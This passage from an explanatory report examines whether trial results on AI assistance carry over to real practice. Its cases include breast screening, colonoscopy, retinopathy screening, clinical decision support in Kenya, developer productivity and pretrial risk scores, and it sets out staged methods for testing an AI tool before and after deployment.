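Radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with no loss of specificity, and the number of readings fell by 44%. This is strong evidence on accuracy because the trial used ordinary patients, working radiologists and random assignment.

The evidence on patient outcomes is weaker. The trial's closest measure of them was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to catch in time. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more).

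With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared afterwards, which leaves about 1.2 of the additional cancers unexplained. Some of these are probably cancers that the next screening round would have found, and earlier treatment may or may not help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused illness, and some of the difference may be chance.

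Sensitivity can't separate these possibilities. Researchers calculate it as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so overdiagnosed cancers raise it too. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 78%

which is most of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%.

Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond the smallest size category (38 against 48). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that most of the extra cancers found at screening were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, which is plausible, but slow-growing cancers that would never cause trouble are also likely to be small. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from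 breast cancer.

Tests on past mammograms would have suggested a larger effect on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the AI that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. If every top score had led to a diagnosis, interval cancers would have dropped by almost half.

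In MASAI, though, a high score only sent the mammogram to two radiologists, who still had to see something worth investigating. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancer. Even with hindsight, they saw no sign of cancer on 69% of them. If Swedish cases are similar, then even if radiologists read every mammogram perfectly, they could prevent at most about 31% of interval cancers.

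Upgrading the AI may not help much with interval cancers either. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5%). A hospital that judged the upgrade by its overall accuracy could easily overestimate how much it would help with them.

Non-randomised studies of screening with AI have found increases in detection similar to the trial's. The European panel cites two, with increases of 17% and 18%, both within MASAI's confidence interval. In the study with the 17% increase, radiologists also had 34% fewer readings and false positives fell by 32%. These similar results make it less likely that the Swedish result depends on a few unusually motivated radiologists, although clinics and radiologists that choose to use AI may differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for.

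MASAI's AI is surely much better than the older software, but other differences may also help explain why it succeeded where the older software failed. The older software only added marks, while MASAI's AI also decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Swedish radiologists also had more room to act on a warning, because they wrongly recalled only about 1.5% of healthy women, while the US radiologists in Lehman's study were already recalling around 9%. The German programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* has two radiologists read each mammogram, as Sweden's does, so MASAI's result is more likely to carry over there than to a US clinic with one reader.

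### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any growths that might become cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and highlights possible growths. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials. In Repici and colleagues' trial of 685 patients, the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. In Wang and colleagues' trial of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with it and 20.3% without it.

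Studies of routine use have generally been less positive. In 2024, Harsh Patel and colleagues pooled eight non-randomised studies with almost 10,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44% of patients when they used the software and 38% when they did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.28).

That conclusion conflicts with the trials less than it seems to. Repici and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.30, with an interval of 1.14 to 1.45, so a true increase of about 20% would be consistent with both their trial and the routine data. The routine data suggest a smaller effect than the trial found, but they don't show that the effect is zero.

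One possible reason for a smaller effect is that the benefit only partly transfers. Doctors who volunteer for a trial may pay more attention to the highlighted areas than doctors who have had the software running in the background for a year. In routine practice, doctors can also switch it off or dismiss its alerts when running late.

The trials might also overstate the effect because the doctors knew when the software was on. They may have searched more carefully, perhaps hoping that the new tool would succeed. In 2020, Pu Wang and colleagues tested this with a sham system that also raised alerts, so that doctors could not tell which system they had. The detection rate was 34% with the real software and 28% with the sham, so knowing the software was on can't explain the whole benefit. The 6-point gain is smaller than in the two trials above, but because the patients and baseline rates differ,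 the difference between the gains doesn't reliably measure the effect of that knowledge.

Confounding could distort the routine data in either direction. If a clinic compares results before and after it buys the software, any change in patients or staff can also affect the comparison. If doctors can choose when to use it, they may turn it on for patients they expect to be difficult. Loss of skill would make the software look better than it is. In one before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. A clinic that compared assisted and unassisted procedures after such a drop would find a benefit even if the software had only restored the doctors' earlier performance.

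Most likely, the benefit is real but shrinks somewhat in ordinary use, and confounding makes its size hard to estimate. The trials and the routine studies differ in both setting and design, so it would be hard to show from these data that failed transfer alone explains their different results.

The benefit's value to patients is even less certain. In Repici's trial, the gain was concentrated in small adenomas. The share of patients with a detected adenoma of up to 5 mm rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Most small adenomas never become cancer, and the ones that do usually take years. Neither trial measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

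### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Google developed a system that detects it from photographs of the eye. In tests on existing photographs, the system's sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google examined what happened when nurses used the system in 11 clinics in Thailand.

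The system did not grade photographs below a certain quality, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 that nurses submitted. Some rooms were too bright for good photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the photograph looked healthy.

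If a clinic refers every patient whose photograph the AI can't grade, referrals can rise sharply without any change in the accuracy of the AI's grades. Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening, 8% of them need a specialist, and the system has 91% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the photographs it can grade. If it could grade every photograph, it would refer about 120 people. If it rejects the photographs of 21% of patients and the clinic refers all of them, the total rises to about 300, including 210 referred only because of a poor photograph.

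Rejecting poor photographs is still sensible, because a confident grade on an unreadable one could leave a patient untreated. But developers had measured accuracy on usable photographs, which couldn't predict the number of extra journeys because that depended on how many photographs were usable.

Accuracy itself seems to have held up quite well. In a prospective study in Thailand, published in 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a prospective trial of 900 people with diabetes, in which a different system that makes the decision without a specialist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. These results are about diagnosis, but screening prevents blindness only if people with the disease reach a specialist and get treatment, so a distant appointment can undo the benefit of a correct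 grade.

### Language models and written cases

Choosing test cases is harder for a general-purpose language model than for AI that reads mammograms, because doctors can use the language model for many kinds of decision. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 US physicians. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six cases.

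The cases came from real patients, but four physicians chose them from a collection of 105, avoiding simple cases and exceedingly rare ones. The researchers also replaced phrases that would give the diagnosis away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash. Each case already contained the patient's history, examination findings and test results.

Participants had to list possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then choose the most likely one and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

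So doctors hardly improved with help from a much stronger AI. One possible reason is that they used it poorly. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts and gave it every case in full, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. Only eight of the 50 physicians used such tools at least weekly. Members of the public had a similar problem in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. The physicians may also have given the AI's advice too little weight, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did.

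The comparison with GPT-4 alone is rather imprecise because it rests on three attempts at the same six cases. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The statistical model accounted for some cases being harder than others, but not for GPT-4 helping more on some cases than on others, so the benefit could be noticeably different with another six cases.

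*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes a second trial with a better result. In it, 92 physicians worked through five written cases about managing a patient's treatment. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), though they took about two minutes longer per case. The benefit therefore depends on the task, even among written cases.

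### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

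*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Within each clinic, Penda had in effect randomly assigned clinicians to have the tool or not. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

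The reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI. Going by the study's other figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. Two reviewers often disagreed about whether the same visit contained an error, but they didn't know which clinicians had AI, so their disagreements are more likely to have made a real difference harder to detect than to have created a false one.

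This result is better than the written diagnostic cases would have suggested, for several plausible reasons. AI Consult ran automatically, so clinicians did not have to think of a question. They had less training than US physicians and probably more to gain. Their patients also had mostly common complaints, whereas Goh and colleagues deliberately avoided simple cases. The difference might also be smaller than it looks, because Goh's interval includes a moderate benefit.

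The way Penda introduced the tool also affected the results. In the first month, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, and the interval included zero. Clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and the software was slow, so its advice sometimes arrived too late. Nobody had noticed the slowness in testing because it appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. An experiment on written cases could not have revealed either problem. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'. The 13% reduction comes from the period after these changes.

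To track progress, Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for clinicians without access, recording its alerts without showing them. By the end of the study, about 20% of visits with AI finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with about 40% without it. Clinicians with AI also began to avoid problems before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

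### From better notes to better health

All the improvements at Penda described so far concern the quality of care as recorded in the notes. In follow-up calls eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

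A later randomised trial in the same network measured patient outcomes more carefully. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported on 9,347 patients who had each seen one of 103 clinical officers. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. The researchers lost track of only about 1% of patients.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
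|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and individual feedback | No extra incentives |
| Diagnosis, from the notes | 16% fewer errors | 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis |
| Treatment, from the notes | 13% fewer errors | 71% higher odds of an appropriate plan |
| Patients, with AI / without | 3.8% / 4.3% not feeling better after 8 days | 2.2% / 2.0% had treatment failure within 14 days |

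The treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two results differ because the raw comparison also reflects differences between clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it corresponds to between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. A small benefit is quite possible, but a large one is unlikely.

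The trial had little chance of detecting a small effect. If AI cut treatment failures by 13%, matching the reduction in treatment errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.74%. Under a standard formula that treats patients as independent, a trial of this size would have only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and it would need roughly 85,000 patients for an 80% chance. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that trials of rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would need more than 100,000.

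Factors other than low power may also explain the result. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a serious error in the notes often has no visible consequence. Some clinicians in the group without AI may also have already learned from the tool. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, and that study found that users began avoiding mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and feedback before the trial, which probably left less room for improvement than elsewhere.

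The notes may also have improved more than the care did. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes and points out what is missing, and the reviewers then judged those same notes. In the earlier study, the largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, as one would expect if part of the benefit was fuller documentation. The trial's checks on specific decisions showed little improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group received correct antibiotic treatment (including no antibiotics when none were needed), compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

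Other evidence suggests that some decisions did change. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI were less likely to prescribe the wrong medication. In the trial, antibiotic spending was about $0.15 per patient lower with AI, and the language model cost about $0.04 per patient.

GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer one might do more for patients, but better advice may not be enough. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed fewer than 20% of them in full, and the experts judged most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

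## How to test whether a result carries over

An organisation that wants to rely on a published result can test it in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Put filtered cases back into the evaluation set, one group at a time.
2. Run the AI on live cases without showing anyone its output.
3. Have the intended users decide those same cases, with and without the AI.
4. Randomise access to the AI in live work.
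5. Keep monitoring, and retest after every model update.

Each stage removes another difference between the experiment and the job, and a clear failure early on saves the cost of the later stages.

### Restoring filtered cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested people and an AI on fact-checking. They started with about 80,000 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages and kept 41,969. They dropped the roughly 3% that lacked enough evidence for a verdict, statements with spelling or grammar mistakes, and statements of poor quality, mostly ones whose truth changes over time, such as a person's age. They found some of the language mistakes using GPT-4o, which was also the AI that advised the participants.

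A website that checks its users' posts can't ignore misspelt ones. It could restore the misspelt statements to the dataset and repeat the comparison, then do the same with statements that go out of date. Statements without enough evidence would need a third possible answer. Restoring one group at a time shows which filter the result depends on. If the site restored every group at once, a gain on one could hide a loss on another.

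Running the AI alone on a restored group costs little, so it makes sense to do that first, then pay participants to work on the groups that change the AI's accuracy most or are most common in real work. But this test is limited to cases that somebody collected. A database of statements written from Wikipedia contains no rumours or photographs with false captions, even if the site restores every statement that was removed.

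### Shadow mode

Researchers can run the AI in shadow mode, recording its output but hiding it from the decision-maker, to measure how accurate it is on a consecutive sample, how many cases it can't process and how long it takes. In the Thai clinics, this would have revealed the problem of rejected photographs before any patient had to make an extra journey. At Penda Health, a shadow run on every visit would probably have shown that the software was slow.

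The staff meanwhile decide the same cases unaided, so the organisation also learns how often only the person is right and how often only the AI is. These results are enough to test a hybridisation rule, because nobody in a hybrid has to see the AI's answer. The estimate could still be somewhat inaccurate, since people who receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI may work differently from people with an ordinary queue.

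Shadow mode can't measure how much the AI's advice improves staff decisions, because staff don't see it. If staff are right on 88% of cases and the AI on 94%, showing staff the AI's answers might raise their accuracy to 96%, or leave it at 88% if they ignore the advice.

### Two-phase sampling

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, but experts can rarely check every live case. Two-phase sampling reduces the number they need to check. The organisation first records easily collected information about every case, such as the AI's answer, its confidence and the staff member's decision. It then sends a sample of cases to experts, choosing rare or informative types more often but always with a known probability.

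Suppose 10,000 reviews arrive at the travel site while its AI runs in shadow mode:

| Type of review | Arrived | Checked by experts | AI errors found | Estimated AI errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common language, AI and moderator agree | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Common language, AI and moderator disagree | 800 | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| Rare language | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 700 | 146 | 560 |

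The experts checked one in 30 of the reviews in the top row, so each error they found there counts as 30. The AI's estimated error rate is 5.6%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 21%.

Two-phase sampling mainly helps with studying the AI's errors and the rare cases. A simple random sample of 700 reviews would estimate the error rate almost as precisely (within about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5), but it would contain only about 39 of the AI's errors instead of 146, and about 14 reviews in rare languages instead of 200.

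In this example, skipping the reviews on which the AI and the moderator agree would miss 180 of the 560 errors, the ones the moderator didn't catch. These reviews also cause most of the uncertainty in the estimated error rate, since finding one more error among them would raise the estimate by 0.3 points.

### Intended users on real cases

The site can now ask its own moderators to judge the 700 reviews with known answers, showing each review to some moderators with the AI's advice and to others without it. This measures t1, the team's accuracy when the AI is right, and t0, its accuracy when the AI is wrong, for the people and cases the site needs to know about.

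However, the AI is wrong on 21% of these reviews but only 5.6% of the site's ordinary ones, and people may become more suspicious of the AI when they see more mistakes. Evans and colleagues avoided a similar problem by mixing their test mammograms into a hospital's normal screening. To bring the AI's error rate back to 5.6%, the site would have to mix the 700 reviews with about 3,000 more on which the AI and the moderator had agreed. The added reviews wouldn't need expert verdicts.

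A test like this still provides little information about long-term habits, and moderators who know it is a test may take more or less care than usual. The site also can't assume that present conditions will last. The table lists conditions to vary deliberately and, for each, a finding that would be evidence against the result carrying over.

| What to vary | What to measure | Finding that counts against transfer |
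|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong | Staff catch a much smaller share of errors when errors are rare |
| Prevalence of the target | Targets missed, false alarms | The AI helps at 50% prevalence but not at the real rate |
| Missing inputs | Overrides, requests for more information | Staff follow the advice just as often when the AI lacks a key fact |
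| Case complexity | Accuracy with and without the AI on each type of case | The gain comes only from simple cases, which are uncommon at work |
| Time pressure | Time per case, overrides of right and wrong advice | Staff stop overriding wrong advice when the queue is long |
| Expertise | Gain for new and for experienced staff | The people who will use the tool gain nothing |
| Length of use | Outcomes, and accuracy with and without the AI after months of use | The gain fades, or staff get worse at working alone |

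The organisation should decide in advance how large a change would count as a failure, because it is too easy to explain away a disappointing result afterwards.

### Varying many features at once

Testing the seven features one at a time takes eight groups of participants, one under standard conditions and one for each change. Each comparison then uses only two groups, or a quarter of the participants. A factorial experiment assigns each change, such as a high error rate or time pressure, to half of all participants, independently of the other changes. Every comparison then uses all the participants, which is as good as testing one feature at a time with four times as many.

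A factorial experiment can also show whether features interact. For example, time pressure might be harmless when the AI is usually right but very harmful when the AI often lacks information. Seven features with two settings each give 128 combinations, and some are hard to arrange because researchers can't randomly assign people ten years' experience. Researchers would also need to weight each combination by how often it occurs in a given workplace, because the simple average over all 128 isn't an estimate for any real workplace.

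Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues have proposed organising whole fields of research this way, an approach they call "integrative experiment design". Researchers would list the features on which experiments can differ, sample combinations of them, and judge each theory by how well it predicts the results of combinations it hasn't been tested on. This would help human-AI research, where most experiments differ in so many ways at once that nobody can tell which difference changed the result.

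### Randomising access in live work

Only a trial in live work can show what happens with real stakes, a real queue of cases and staff who are free to ignore the tool. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an AI tend to differ from those who don't. The organisation has to decide whether to randomise cases, people or sites.

Randomising cases is the most precise option because each person works both with and without the AI, so differences between people largely cancel out. But seeing the AI's advice in one case can affect how the same person decides others (spillover), as may have happened in the Dane County trial. Randomising cases also can't measure the effects of repeated exposure.

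Randomising people avoids that problem, although colleagues can still pass on what they learn from the AI. Randomising whole sites prevents most of this spillover, but leaves few units to compare. The cost in precision depends on the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person or site, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people or between sites. Suppose a trial covers 10,000 decisions by 40 moderators, each making 250, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is about 13.5, so the trial is about as informative as one with 740 independent decisions. With ten sites of 1,000 decisions each and a ρ of 0.02, the equivalent is about 480.

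*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines. One of its main recommendations is to randomise at the level where people influence one another. For example, if teammates share the AI's output, the trial should randomise whole teams rather than individuals.

The guidelines also recommend recording who actually uses AI, because people in the control group can often open a chatbot on their own. Imagine that using AI raises accuracy by 10 points, and that 80% of the group with access uses it, along with 30% of the control group. The measured difference is then

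(0.80 − 0.30) × 10 = 5 points

The guidelines treat this comparison of the groups as assigned, called intention-to-treat, as the main result. Dividing it by the difference in use (0.50) recovers the 10 points, if access affects accuracy only through use. The intention-to-treat figure is usually the better forecast for a manager, who can offer a tool but can't make people use it well. It also compares the official tool with what staff would otherwise do, which may include using a chatbot.

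Some of the recommendations make a trial easier to interpret but less like ordinary use. Keeping the model version fixed makes it clear what the trial tested, but staff may receive a different version a month later. The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new claims, p < 0.005 instead of 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research. Its template for reporting results is still useful because it requires researchers to name the population, task, type of AI access, comparison and period before they claim an effect.

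### Cases that never enter a field study

Studies of live work also select cases. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Earlier experiments had found that AI sped up programming by 21% and 56%, but on tasks that researchers had made up, such as building a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced developers to list real work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Because the developers had to list each task before the toss, they couldn't choose easier tasks for one condition.

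The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The contrast with the earlier experiments suggests that their results didn't carry over, though the developers and AI tools also differed. The tasks weren't a complete sample of the developers' work, because Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of at most two hours, or longer ones split into parts.

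METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

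In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer withholds those three, the study will measure a saving of only 5%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

In the second study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these estimates probably understate the benefit and considers them very weak evidence of its size. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

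None of the remedies METR is considering fully solves the problem. Randomising by developer removes the reason to withhold particular tasks, but developers who dislike working without AI may then refuse to join, and the results are less precise. Giving everyone the same tasks prevents withholding, but the tasks are then curated again. A private log of all the developer's tasks, including those withheld, would at least show how much and what kind of work is missing.

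Asking people how much AI helps them isn't a good substitute for measuring the effect, as the mistaken estimates in the first trial show. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between estimated and measured effects. The rise may well be real, but METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the estimates.

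### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A trial that includes every case can still lack the right answer for many of them. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have come back if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects medicine, because doctors rarely do a biopsy on someone whose scan they judged normal.

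*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the Dane County trial and shows how randomisation can partly solve the problem. The judge in the trial chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying a deposit. An algorithm scored the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a crime and committing a violent crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation.

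Imagine two randomly formed groups of 1,000 defendants:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then misconduct | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 600 | 570 | −30 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 | +50 |

The score seems to help, because there is less misconduct. But some of the people who received cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond, and the data don't show how many. Random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well. If 30 fewer of them received a signature bond, about 30 more must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The change in the total number of errors is therefore

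−20 + 30 = +10

so the judge made more mistakes with the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this method identifies the change in errors even though the number of errors in each group remains unknown. The answer also depends on how bad each error is. If an unnecessary cash bail counts half as much as a wrongly granted signature bond, the change is −20 + 0.5 × 30 = −5, and the score helped.

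In the real data (1,891 cases), the judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it and 75.5% of the time after seeing it. The share of defendants who received cash bail hardly changed (25.2% and 25.6%), and the error rate did not change significantly. The recommendation therefore influenced some decisions without making them detectably more accurate. A company that measured only how often its staff accepted the AI's advice might have counted this as a success.

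The algorithm never decided a case by itself in the trial, so its accuracy without a judge is harder to estimate. In 7% to 9% of cases, the algorithm recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, so the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the algorithm. They could still conclude that the algorithm alone would have imposed considerably more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did.

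This study left out cases too, because the researchers analysed only first-arrest cases to make spillover less likely. The score might have helped more or less with people whom the police arrested again. The researchers also used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method. Still, the finding is typical of research on AI in courts. Dyevre's (2026) review, *Man and machine*, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

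The county ended randomization before the final analysis was available. According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the trial ran for two and a half years, and the county planned to provide scores for all eligible defendants from January 2020. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final report four years later in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Once every case has a score, no comparison group remains.

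### Predicting the effect of untested policies

There are far more ways to combine people and an AI than anyone can test. The AI might decide some cases alone, show people its exact confidence on others, or only give a rough warning. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method that uses a single experiment to predict how such policies will perform.

The AI gives each statement a calibrated probability of being true, so 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI tells them the probability is x. A policy's predicted accuracy is the average over all cases, using V(x) for each case that goes to a person and the larger of x and 1 − x for each case that the AI decides alone.

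The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, they must do equally well when "70%" describes a single statement and when it is the average for a group of statements rated 50% and 90%. The assumption can still hold if people put too little weight on the AI's advice or try less hard when it seems confident, as long as they respond to the same number in the same way.

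In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited through Prolific each judged 30 statements and saw GPT-4o's probability for each one. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies and tested the policies on new participants two months later.

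| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without case-by-case advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
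| People decide everything without case-by-case advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points, and the method correctly identified the best policy. It also did much better than assuming that people's unaided accuracy on a type of case stays the same when they get advice. For statements that the AI rated as probably false, that assumption predicts an accuracy of 61%, while the new method predicted 73%, which matched the observed accuracy.

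The method was less successful at predicting augmentation, which an organisation deciding whether to buy the tool would care about most. It predicted that seeing the AI's probability would raise people's accuracy by 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. The gain is the difference between two accuracies, so small errors in opposite directions added up. Part of the error arose because people who saw the AI's probabilities did slightly worse in the second stage than in the first. The researchers think the rest arose because statements the AI is confident about are also a bit easier for people, which breaks the method's assumption.

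The validation tested new policies on the same task and database, with participants from the same source, so it doesn't show that V would be the same for professional fact-checkers or for rumours on social media. However, another organisation could measure V with its own staff and cases, then compare many policies without a separate trial of each.

### Monitoring and model updates

A new model can change the result even if the staff and the cases stay the same. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used their method to predict the effect of replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements and reused the V they had measured in 2024.

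| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people under the last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who saw the AI's probability were predicted to do slightly better than GPT-4o alone but 3.4 points worse than Sol alone, so the same form of assistance would no longer produce complementarity with Sol.

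This is a forecast, since no participant worked with Sol. The statements that still leave Sol unsure are probably harder than the ones that left GPT-4o unsure, so people may be right less often than V predicts. The labels are also a problem, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. A small group of people and experts could help with both problems by judging the cases on which the new model is unsure.

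An update can make the team less accurate even if it makes the AI more accurate. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and the staff, who know its weaknesses, catch 60 of them. The new model makes 60 errors, but 40 are of a kind the staff haven't seen. If they catch 60% of the familiar errors and 10% of the new ones, 44 errors get through instead of 40. Before switching, the organisation can run the new model in shadow mode on recent cases with known answers and show staff examples of its new mistakes.

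Between updates, the easiest thing to monitor is how often staff override the AI, but a fall could mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking. The organisation can tell which by slipping old cases with known answers into the queue, including some that the AI gets wrong. With 30 such errors a month, it could estimate the share that staff catch to within about 18 percentage points, by the sample-size formula used earlier. That is enough to notice a collapse in checking within a month, but detecting a slower decline would take about seven months of these cases, which would narrow the margin to 7 points.
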